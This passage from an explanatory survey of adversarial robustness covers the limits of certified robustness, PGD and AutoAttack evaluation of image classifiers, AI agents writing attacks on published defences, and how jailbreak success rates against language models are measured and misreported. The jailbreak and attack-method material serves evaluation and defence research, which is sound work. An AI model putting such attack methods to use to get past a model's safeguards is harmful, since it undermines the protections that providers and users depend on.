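With full smoothing, 60.3% of the articles keep their correct label under every possible edit of up to three tokens, including edits that no attack has tried. The certificate doesn't cover a paraphrase that replaces ten words, even if it means the same thing, but it does cover an inserted "not", which can reverse the meaning. That reversal rarely matters when classifying news articles by topic, but it would matter when classifying reviews as positive or negative.

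The method also needs a fixed set of classes to vote on. Free-form answers from a language model seldom match word for word, so they have no obvious majority. Smoothing can certify that a filter's label for a prompt or an answer won't change under a limited number of edits, but this doesn't guarantee that the label is correct or that the language model's output is harmless.

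## What a robustness certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same under small changes to the input, whether or not the answer is right. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen and colleagues (2025) base much of their case on this difference between stable and correct answers. They argue that researchers present certified systems as reliable protection against attackers, but the certificates offer much less to the people who run those systems.

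### Certified wrong answers

Any input that isn't exactly on a decision boundary is some distance from the nearest one, so it can have a certified radius even if the model misclassifies it or an attacker has already altered it.

In the first section's linear example, the point (2, 1) is 0.8 from the border. If an attacker moves it 1.3 straight towards the border, it crosses to (1.22, 2.04), where the score is −2.5. That point is 0.5 from the border, so it gets a valid certificate of radius 0.5 for the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates can't be used to distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, because both can be certified.

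Even a classifier that gives every input the same class earns a certificate at every point and every radius, though it has learned nothing. Attackers can also deliberately search for wrong predictions that can be certified. The algorithm in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) shrinks a region until a verifier can prove that the network gives the same wrong class throughout it.

### How certificates can help an attacker

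Cullen and colleagues also argue that a certified radius doesn't measure the effort an attack would take, because attackers can use certificates to guide their search. An attacker who knows that an input has a radius of 0.8 can skip all smaller perturbations. For the linear classifier, one step of that length in the steepest direction reaches the decision boundary.

An attacker can also use a certificate for an adversarial example. The attacked point above has a certified radius of 0.5, so the attacker can move it almost that far back towards the original and the classifier will still get it wrong. This reduces the total change from 1.3 to just over 0.8, which makes the change harder to notice.

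The guarantee still holds, since the resulting adversarial example is outside the original radius. The radius sets a minimum size for a successful change, but it doesn't limit how quickly an attacker can find one. Keeping the radius secret gives little protection if the attacker can compute it from a copy of the model.

### The defenders' reply

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so a constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes correctness part of the certificate itself by requiring the true class to have a positive margin throughout the perturbation set. A wrong prediction fails this condition at the original input, where another class scores higher.

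The guarantee also holds against new attacks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a certificate covers every change below a stated size, while tests on known cases give no information about changes that nobody tried. The guarantee assumes that the proof applies to the network as it actually runs, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that rounding can prevent this.

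Certificates are also useful for attacked inputs. Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most ε in L2, and the system receives an input with a certified radius larger than ε. The original input is within that radius, so the model gives it the same class. The operator doesn't need to know whether an attack took place, because an attack can't have changed the answer. In the linear example, the attacked point had a radius of 0.5 only because the attacker had moved it by 1.3.

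Cullen and colleagues concede that an attacker who stays within the limit can't change a certified class. They also accept that an operator can act on a missing certificate, for example by sending the input to a person.

However, as with abstention in smoothing, an attacker may be able to trigger a flag by making a clean input lose its certificate without changing its class. An input is guaranteed to keep a certified radius of ε after a change of size ε only if its original radius is at least 2ε. In Lin and colleagues' ImageNet results for standard smoothing, certified accuracy was 45.4% at radius 0.5 and 34.6% at radius 1.0. An attacker who can make changes of up to 0.5 may therefore be able to trigger a flag on about a quarter of the images whose correct class is guaranteed at that radius.

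### Unknown errors among certified predictions

The reply is convincing for attackers who stay within the limit, but the criticism still holds for wrong answers. Nobody knows the true class when the system is in use, so the system can certify only that its prediction is stable.

Certified accuracy also doesn't measure how often certified predictions are wrong. One of the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255 and misclassified 16.46% of the unaltered images. Depending on how many of those misclassified images could be certified for their wrong class, anywhere from none to about 20% of the certified predictions would be wrong. Someone deciding whether to rely on certified predictions needs this figure, and researchers could get it by running the verifier on the misclassified images too. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification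 Performance* (Franco, 2024) evaluates certification separately from correctness and examines whether a certified prediction is sure to be right.

Cullen and colleagues want researchers to develop clear criteria for practitioners to use in judging certification schemes. They also want the field to address the false sense of security that users may get from the word "guaranteed". Schemes are hard to compare partly because an L2 radius shrinks so much when converted to L-infinity.

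A certificate also applies to only one trained network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found that networks trained identically except for the random seed varied enormously in certified robustness. An engineer who retrains a model therefore has to certify it again, and comparing methods using only one network for each could easily be misleading.

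### Changes outside the perturbation set

Some harmless changes are far larger than the certified radius. Suppose light fog raises every pixel's brightness by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In L-infinity, this change is about 25/255, three times the commonly used limit of 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, its L2 size is 5.5, while the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the previous section's tables was 1.0. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which is the largest possible L-infinity change. Enlarging the norm ball to include such changes would also include images that belong to other classes.

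A better solution is to define the perturbation set by the transformation itself. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) does this for rotation, scaling and combinations of such transformations. Its method uses sampling and optimisation to find linear bounds on the transformed image for a given range of angles, which a verifier can use. The set has only a few parameters, such as the angle, instead of thousands of independent pixels. But the designer needs a formula for the transformation, and there is no comparably simple one for snow on a road sign or for every way of rewording a sentence.

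The output condition can be wrong as well. *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a preprint about models that interpret brain signals, found that a model can pass a certificate-style check and still fail at its task under attack. The check limited how much the outputs could change. If the limit lets scores move by 0.2 and the two leading classes are 0.1 apart, the predicted class can change while the scores stay within the limit. The preprint recommends reporting such checks together with attacks and statistical tests.

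The right condition is even harder to write down for more general safety goals. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that practical limits engineers have long known about are a reason to doubt that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

### Counterexamples that aren't mistakes

A perturbation set can also be too broad, including changes that make an input look like a different class. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a handwritten 0 that looks like a 6 after a permitted change. If the network classifies the changed image as a 6, the verifier reports a violation, even though an expert might accept that answer. Afzal and colleagues call such a report a false positive.

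They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. In place of experts, they used a panel of nine other classifiers for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, and normally accepted any label that about 30% of the panel chose. They report false positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these match only one network and one perturbation size for each dataset. In their full results, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives.

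They also checked the counterexamples for one network per dataset by hand:

| Dataset | Counterexamples | False positives according to the panel | False positives according to the manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports 12.86% for the manual MNIST check, but its counts work out to the 11.4% shown here. The panel identified 35 of the 79 false positives for MNIST and 8 of the 35 for CIFAR-10, so it was a poor substitute for manual checking.

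Afzal and colleagues then changed the property to let the network give any label that the panel had accepted for the original image. Across 993 images on the same MNIST network, manually confirmed false positives fell from 79 to 22, genuine counterexamples rose from 616 to 660, and proofs rose from 294 to 307. When the new property ruled out a false positive, the verifier usually found a real mistake elsewhere in the same perturbation set. The usual property was too strict for a few images, but this strictness explains very little of the network's low robustness.

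### The shape of the certified region

Certificates can also describe regions other than norm balls, such as a box with a separate range for each input value. Most earlier methods look for the box with the greatest volume, but Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?*, maximise what they call the apothem. In geometry, this is the distance from the centre of a regular polygon to the middle of a side. Maximising it favours boxes without any short sides.

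For the linear classifier, a box centred on (2, 1) stays on one side of the border as long as 3a + 4b is less than 4, where a and b are the distances the box extends in each direction along x₁ and x₂.

| Aim | a | b | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest area | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Greatest distance to the nearest side | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.31 |

The areas are almost equal, but the second box protects against larger changes to x₂. With many inputs, boxes of similar volume can differ much more in the protection they give. In a box with 784 dimensions, one side can become 1,000 times shorter without reducing the volume if every other side becomes 0.9% longer. An attacker would then need only a tiny change in the short direction to leave the box.

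A long, thin region can still be useful when the inputs vary by different amounts, as temperature and pressure readings might. *ANCER*, a smoothing method that maximises volume, produces regions that can be considerably larger than a ball because the nearest decision boundary doesn't limit them in every direction.

Papamichail and colleagues prove that no algorithm that relies on calls to a verifier can find the box with the greatest volume in reasonable time, even if the calls take no time. Their own method needs a number of calls that grows linearly with the diameter of the input domain. They also compute an outer box that contains every input of a class. Any certified box for that class must fit inside the outer box, which limits how much a certificate could improve. In a preliminary comparison on the image datasets MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the shortest side of their certified boxes was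 at least twice as long as in earlier work.

### Certificates for a metric

Some certificates prove only that someone calculated a number correctly. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, want to let an outsider check how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to new data, without seeing the training data. This property, called generalisation, cannot be measured exactly because the distribution of future data is unknown, so they certify a substitute called directional sharpness.

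This metric concerns small changes to the model's weights, not its inputs. The algorithm takes a small random batch of training examples and estimates the sharpness, which is how much the model's loss would rise under the worst small change to the weights. It then adjusts the weights slightly, using a training method that favours low sharpness, and repeats the measurement on a new batch. After five or ten steps, it divides each squared sharpness by the loss on that batch and takes the standard deviation of the logarithms of these ratios. A low result means the sharpness stayed fairly steady relative to the loss.

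The model's owner can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that keeps the data secret, to show that the metric's value is below a public threshold. Tan and colleagues state that the proof verifies this value but doesn't prove the metric's link with generalisation. The proof also relies on outside assurance that the training data are authentic.

The evidence linking directional sharpness to the gap between test loss and training loss comes mainly from experiments. Across 1,152 networks, the two had a Kendall correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.58 for the best older sharpness measure. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.70 means that directional sharpness ranks about 85% of pairs of networks in the right order. A theorem supports part of the link by showing that, under certain assumptions, a model is unstable if its sharpness grows exponentially, but steady sharpness over a few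 steps doesn't prove that the model is stable.

Tan and colleagues also compared five pairs of networks that looked equally accurate in the available test. One network in each pair had a fault, such as having been trained on wrong labels, and the faulty network had higher directional sharpness in every pair. The difference was largest for a network with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Its directional sharpness was about 16 times that of its normal counterpart.

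An evaluator still has to set the threshold using models of known quality on similar tasks. In one test, two networks scored 1.1 and 5.7, and the one with the lower score generalised better. Any threshold between those values would separate them, but another task might need a different one. Even a well-chosen threshold can't exclude every backdoor. As Tan and colleagues point out, a model can generalise well in the usual sense and still contain a backdoor, because the trigger may never occur in normal data.

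## Testing image classifiers by attacking them

Testers can measure accuracy under attack on networks far too large for a verifier, but the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weak attack makes this figure too high, and for several years researchers published defences that looked strong because they had been tested with weak attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). It usually starts from a random point in the perturbation set and tries to increase the model's loss L, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. For an L-infinity limit of ε, each step is

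x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x))).

The sign function moves every pixel by the step size α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves back any pixel that has gone more than ε from its original value.

For example, an attack on the linear classifier from the first section might start at the original point (2, 1), with a limit of 0.6 and a step size of 0.25. The first two steps lower x₁ and raise x₂, which reduces the score from 4 to 2.25 and then to 0.5. A third full step would put each coordinate 0.75 from its original value, so the projection reduces that distance to 0.6. The result is (1.4, 1.6), where the score is −0.2 and the class has changed. A single step of 0.6 would have led to the same point, because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so many small steps usually work better than the one large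 step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the attacker's effort matters. They used adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples that an attack finds for it along the way. They then attacked their MNIST network with an L-infinity limit of 0.3:

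| Attack | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM, one step | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

An image counts towards accuracy only if the attack fails from every starting point, so adding starting points can never raise the measured accuracy. An attack that used 50 times as many gradient calculations as 40 steps from one starting point lowered accuracy by another 3.9 points. On a CIFAR-10 network, with changes to each pixel limited to 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% after one step, 50.0% after seven and 45.8% after twenty.

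Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, although they accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

### Gradient masking

PGD depends on gradients that lead towards a wrong class. Where the gradient is zero, PGD stops changing the image, and the test counts the model as robust on that image. This problem, called gradient masking, also made CLEVER scores too high.

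Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 10, 7 and 2. Multiplying all its scores by 100 changes no prediction, so its robustness stays the same. But the second class now has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The usual loss then has a gradient of exactly zero, so PGD can't move from its starting point.

Defences can cause the same problem by rounding the image, as in Goodfellow's staircase example, or by adding random changes that make each gradient unreliable. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes masked and obfuscated gradients as the most common reasons for incorrect claims of robustness.

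Some false claims of robustness are easy to spot. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. At that limit, no classifier can be more accurate than one that gives every image the same class. Mądry and colleagues point out that Uri Shaham and colleagues nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, after testing only with FGSM.

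### Adaptive attacks on published defences

An adaptive attack takes account of how a particular defence works. One example is ignoring a rounding step when computing gradients, as CLEVER's developers did. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Carlini and colleagues list four re-evaluations that broke many defences at once:

| Year | Researchers | Defences broken |
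|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Carlini and Wagner | 10 |
| 2018 | Athalye, Carlini and Wagner | 8 |
| 2020 | Tramèr and colleagues | 13 |
| 2022 | Croce and colleagues | 9 |

The ten from 2017 were methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) puts the 2018 count at seven. Developers of several defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined had already tested them with adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak. Designing an attack for a specific defence therefore does not guarantee that the attack is good.

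### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and the result depends on who tries. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and uses the standard cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR works the same way but uses a different loss. It divides the gap between the correct class and its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the example above, this ratio is 3/8 both before and after multiplying the scores by 100, so the gradient doesn't vanish.
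- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the class.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models and, according to Talluri, found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

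AutoAttack also gives lower robust accuracy than long runs of PGD. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares it with 100-step PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack for eleven of the listed classifiers. One of them led another by 2.4 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack. The PGD result alone would have suggested that the first was clearly more robust, but a difference of 0.7 points on 1,000 images is too small to show which one is.

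### The RobustBench ranking

AutoAttack is the standard test in RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers described in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. In a table from late 2020, four defences for CIFAR-10 had accuracies between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack, little better than an undefended network's 0%. Two of them had appeared at major conferences. The network from Mądry and colleagues' paper had 44.04% accuracy, close to the 45.8% they had reported.

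The ranking restricts which models may enter because a fixed test is more likely than an adaptive one to overestimate robustness. Entries normally need usable gradients, must give the same output each time for the same input, and can't run an optimisation for every prediction. *RobustBench*, the paper on the ranking, also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, particularly where AutoAttack gives a warning that its robustness estimate may be too high.

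Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leading models as of July 2026:

| Data and limit | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

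In late 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.87% under L-infinity attacks and 80.53% under L2 attacks. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the current records are about two years old. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

All four leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a network after adversarial training. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to their channel's average with that average, so small changes to those values have no effect. This operation is flat near the average, so it could also hide gradients. Attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack, are therefore an important check on these models.

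Robustness still lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 defended models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Under L-infinity limits, the defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The leading defended model on ImageNet scores 12.2 points below the best undefended classifier, which reaches 91.0%.

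### Attacked and certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at the same limits is often much lower. Ladner and colleagues tested two certified CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and the better one had a certified accuracy of 35.49%. That is 39.8 points below the leading accuracy under attack, though other networks may have achieved higher certified accuracy.

Loose bounds account for very little of this gap, because even a perfect verifier could raise the certified figure only to 36.83%. The other 38 points are a difference between two networks, probably caused mainly by training one of them to be provably robust. The certified network classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, which is lower than the leader's accuracy under attack. The networks also differ in size and design, so training may not explain the whole difference.

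Loose bounds are the main obstacle to verifying the RobustBench leader. Its developers didn't train it to have tight bounds, and a verifier would probably prove very little about a network of that size. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be close to 75.28% or well below it.

Running a verifier and an attack on the same network keeps differences in training from affecting the comparison. *LipShiFT* (2025) applies AutoAttack to networks with Lipschitz certificates, but at an L2 limit of 36/255, or about 0.14. That is less than a third of RobustBench's limit of 0.5, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

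At the L2 limit of 0.5, the smoothing results in the earlier section were 48.4% for an ensemble and 78.4% for UCAN, compared with 87.28% for the leading model under attack. If other researchers confirm UCAN's figure, the gap between smoothing and the leader is under nine points. On ImageNet, an L-infinity limit of 4/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of 6.1. The largest ImageNet radius in the earlier section was 3.0, where certified accuracy was 12%, so there is no smoothing result comparable with the ImageNet leader's 62.12%.

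### Whether a fixed set of attacks is enough

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack seems close to the best attack currently available. For five models, the 2020 RobustBench table lists the robust accuracy from the model's own paper because the attacks there reduced it further than AutoAttack did. The differences were between 0.01 and 0.06 points.

The evidence is less reassuring for other defences, such as diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to clean it before classification. Talluri describes 2025 research which found that earlier tests had computed the gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly and used too few random draws. With both errors corrected, the defence collapsed, even when it took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. AutoAttack can't correct a wrong gradient supplied by the tester's code.

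Talluri also reports that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients for some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to robustness. The first-order stationarity condition can help reveal this masking by measuring how close an attack's final point is to a local maximum of the loss. If the point is far from one, the attack hasn't converged, and its failure to find an adversarial example is little evidence that the model is robust.

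Another attack, Margin Decomposition, deals with cases where one part of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the search in a poor direction. It was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so AutoAttack overstates the robustness of most of them. An overstatement of a tenth of a point would hardly affect a ranking, but one of five points could reorder much of it.

A stronger attack within one norm still doesn't test a model against other kinds of change. MultiRobustBench tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Even models with good average results did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging combination of attack and strength. A high place in an L-infinity ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who can also rotate the image or change its colours.

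### AI agents that test defences

AI agents could reduce the effort that adaptive testing takes. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark from 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. For each defence, an agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must write an attack. A defence counts as broken if the attack reduces its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

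The best agent on the published defences, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence in a standard format | 31 |
| Obtain usable gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful PGD attack | 11 |

More attacks failed because of problems running the defence's code than at any later stage. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that this version lacks. To get around masked gradients, one agent replaced an operation's gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which gave the attack a useless direction.

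The simplified defences were easier to break. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 (75%), but only 13% of the published ones. In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, all the agents together broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the published ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published ones. These models are from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

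An agent's success is easy to check by running its images through the classifier. A failure is much weaker evidence about the defence, because the agent may have been unable to run the code at all. Agents are therefore much more useful for rejecting bad defences than for confirming good ones. In the 2025 tests, each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, cheap enough to try on every new defence. *Claudini* (2026), which used agents to improve attacks on language models, argues that such automated search should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

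Talluri's own tool checks for gradient masking before running any long attack, and ranks models with a faster score based on how well the network separates the classes internally. He reports a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's ranking, which means that the two rankings put at least about 90% of model pairs in the same order. The score could help decide which models to test first, but a high score gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on a model's robustness.

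### Robustness to random damage

Rain, blur and camera noise can also cause errors, though nobody chooses them for that purpose. ImageNet-C adds artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as compression to the ImageNet test images. It has 15 main types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The software toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025) uses the standard score for ImageNet-C, mean corruption error (mCE).

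For each type, the evaluator adds up the model's error rates at the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet. The mCE is the average of these ratios over all types, multiplied by 100, and lower is better. Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, which add up to 200, and AlexNet's add up to 400. The model misclassified 40% of the foggy images, but its score for fog is 50 because it made half as many errors as AlexNet. The average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 40 on fourteen types and 120 on the last has an mCE of 45.3, even though it makes more errors than AlexNet on the last type.

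Mean corruption error (mCE) is a poor guide to worst-case robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Such models can differ a lot in mCE, but those differences barely help predict their performance under a strong attack.

The smoothing formula for Gaussian noise helps to explain why, though there is no such formula for fog or blur. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes a classifier misread a CIFAR-10 image 1% of the time. If the nearby class border is flat, it is only 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away in L2, while the noise has a typical length of 5.5. Almost all of that length is in directions that don't lead to the border. Reducing the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would increase the distance only to 0.31. In this example, worst-case distance rises with performance under noise, but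 a large improvement in performance gives only a small increase in distance.

Worst-case results don't predict corruption error well either. If a corruption stays within the perturbation set, the model's accuracy on it is at least its robust accuracy. But the light fog in the previous section changed every pixel by about 25/255, so even perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would not guarantee any level of accuracy on it. A camera system that must handle both bad weather and attackers needs both tests.

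## Success rates of attacks on language models

Attacks on image classifiers stay within a perturbation set, but attacks on language models have no comparable limit because text has no natural notion of a small change. The text certificates described earlier limit the number of changed tokens, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. An attacker who wants forbidden text from a chatbot also has no original input to stay close to, and can write any prompt.

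A language model's outputs are also harder to check. A program can check a classifier's output by comparing it with the correct class, but a language model may reply with a refusal, a partial answer, a story or nonsense, and a judge has to decide whether the reply counts as harmful. The judge may count harmless replies as harmful, so the success rate of an attack on a language model, unlike a classifier's accuracy under attack, doesn't give a reliable bound on robustness.

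A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks reword the request, translate it or place it in a story, and others use an automated search to find text that makes a refusal less likely.

### What the rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets at least one harmful answer. With n requests and K attempts at each,

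ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₜ J(i, t),

where J(i, t) is 1 if the judge labels the answer to request i on attempt t as harmful, and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, the rate counts requests and not attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. It means little without the list of requests, the number of attempts, the way of combining them and the judge.

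Suppose a tester tries two attack templates on ten requests. One succeeds on four requests and the other on three different ones. The better template has a success rate of 40%, but at least one of the two works on 70% of the requests. Researchers have published both kinds of figure under the same name, "Top-1". The 40% is also likely to be a slight overestimate if the tester used the same ten requests to choose the template.

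### The number of attempts

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The attack success rate for the same model can therefore be 2% or 87%, depending on whether the attacker gets one attempt or 100.

This calculation assumes that all requests are equally easy. If half of them have a 4% chance per attempt and the rest never succeed, the average single-attempt rate is still 2%, but the rate after 100 attempts is only 49%. If 2% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate after 100 attempts stays at 2%. A single-attempt rate is therefore not enough to predict the success rate over repeated attempts.

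Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the differences between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have never succeeded then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts and α is one of the distribution's two parameters. A tester who has measured the rate after n attempts can estimate it for a larger N:

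ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if the rate after 100 attempts is 70% and α is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 88%.

Feng and colleagues tested a formula that predicts attack success rates, using 159 requests, three attacks, two models and two judges. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12.0 points, partly because it predicts no chance of success for any request where the first 100 attempts failed. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

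The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack using specially trained text had a higher success rate than one using random spelling changes after one attempt, but a lower rate by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the rates were 75% for the trained text and 93% for the spelling changes.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. If it catches a share c of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, a single-attempt test gives on average

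measured rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

Suppose two systems both fail on 10% of requests, and a judge catches 90% of the real failures on each. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the first system's safe answers and 20% of the second's, the measured failure rates are 13.5% and 27%. The second system then appears to fail twice as often as the first, although their real failure rates are the same.

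An evaluator who knows c and f can calculate the true rate as (measured rate − f)/(c − f). This gives 10% for both systems. But the correction is sensitive to errors in f. Using 25% instead of 20% for the second system would give about 3%.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make their attack success rates look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge classifies 80% of the answers from each system correctly, and both systems have a true attack success rate of 50%. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system.

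In one published case, changing the judge reversed which of two models had the higher attack success rate. The rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT.

Repeated attempts at a request make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, then 50 attempts per request produce a measured success rate of 39.5% on a model that never gives a harmful answer.

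### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two attack success rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that the quantities the two rates estimate be worth comparing. A medical trial would break this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The second is measurement validity, which requires the test's requests and judge to represent the harms the evaluator wants to measure.

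They found that a well-known comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B does not meet the first condition. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack, which varies the settings the model uses to choose words, and 31% for a rival that optimises the prompt. Their attack drew 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while the rival drew one answer after optimising the prompt. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

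Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers per request under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random). The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Most of the attack's apparent strength therefore came from repeated tries.

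A larger study by Junjie Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts but gave the baseline, the unchanged request, only one. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline success rate was 31%, and the best jailbreak reached 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues made the unchanged requests 50 times at a high temperature, the rate was 83%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the five-point difference is uncertain. High temperatures also produce incoherent text that a judge may mistake for a harmful answer, so the 83% may be too high.

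The same study's "harmful" requests about adult content included asking for tips on using adult dating apps and asking how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these does not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading, so a high success rate in this category is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

Chu and colleagues also reported that jailbreaks on political requests succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against the policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would have been a clear violation for one request, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two. Many were questions about whether the model could do a task, and they left out the details it needed. Given a request for help with social media posts for an unspecified campaign,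 Llama 3 asked for more information.

Even when the requests are valid, comparing attack success rates between categories of harm can be misleading. Nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests, so a higher rate for one category may only mean that its requests were easier.

### Three attempts at a standard

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test procedures in earlier papers. Their benchmark has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images, and they used it to compare 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. They reserved 410 behaviours for final testing and forbade developers to tune attacks or defences on them.

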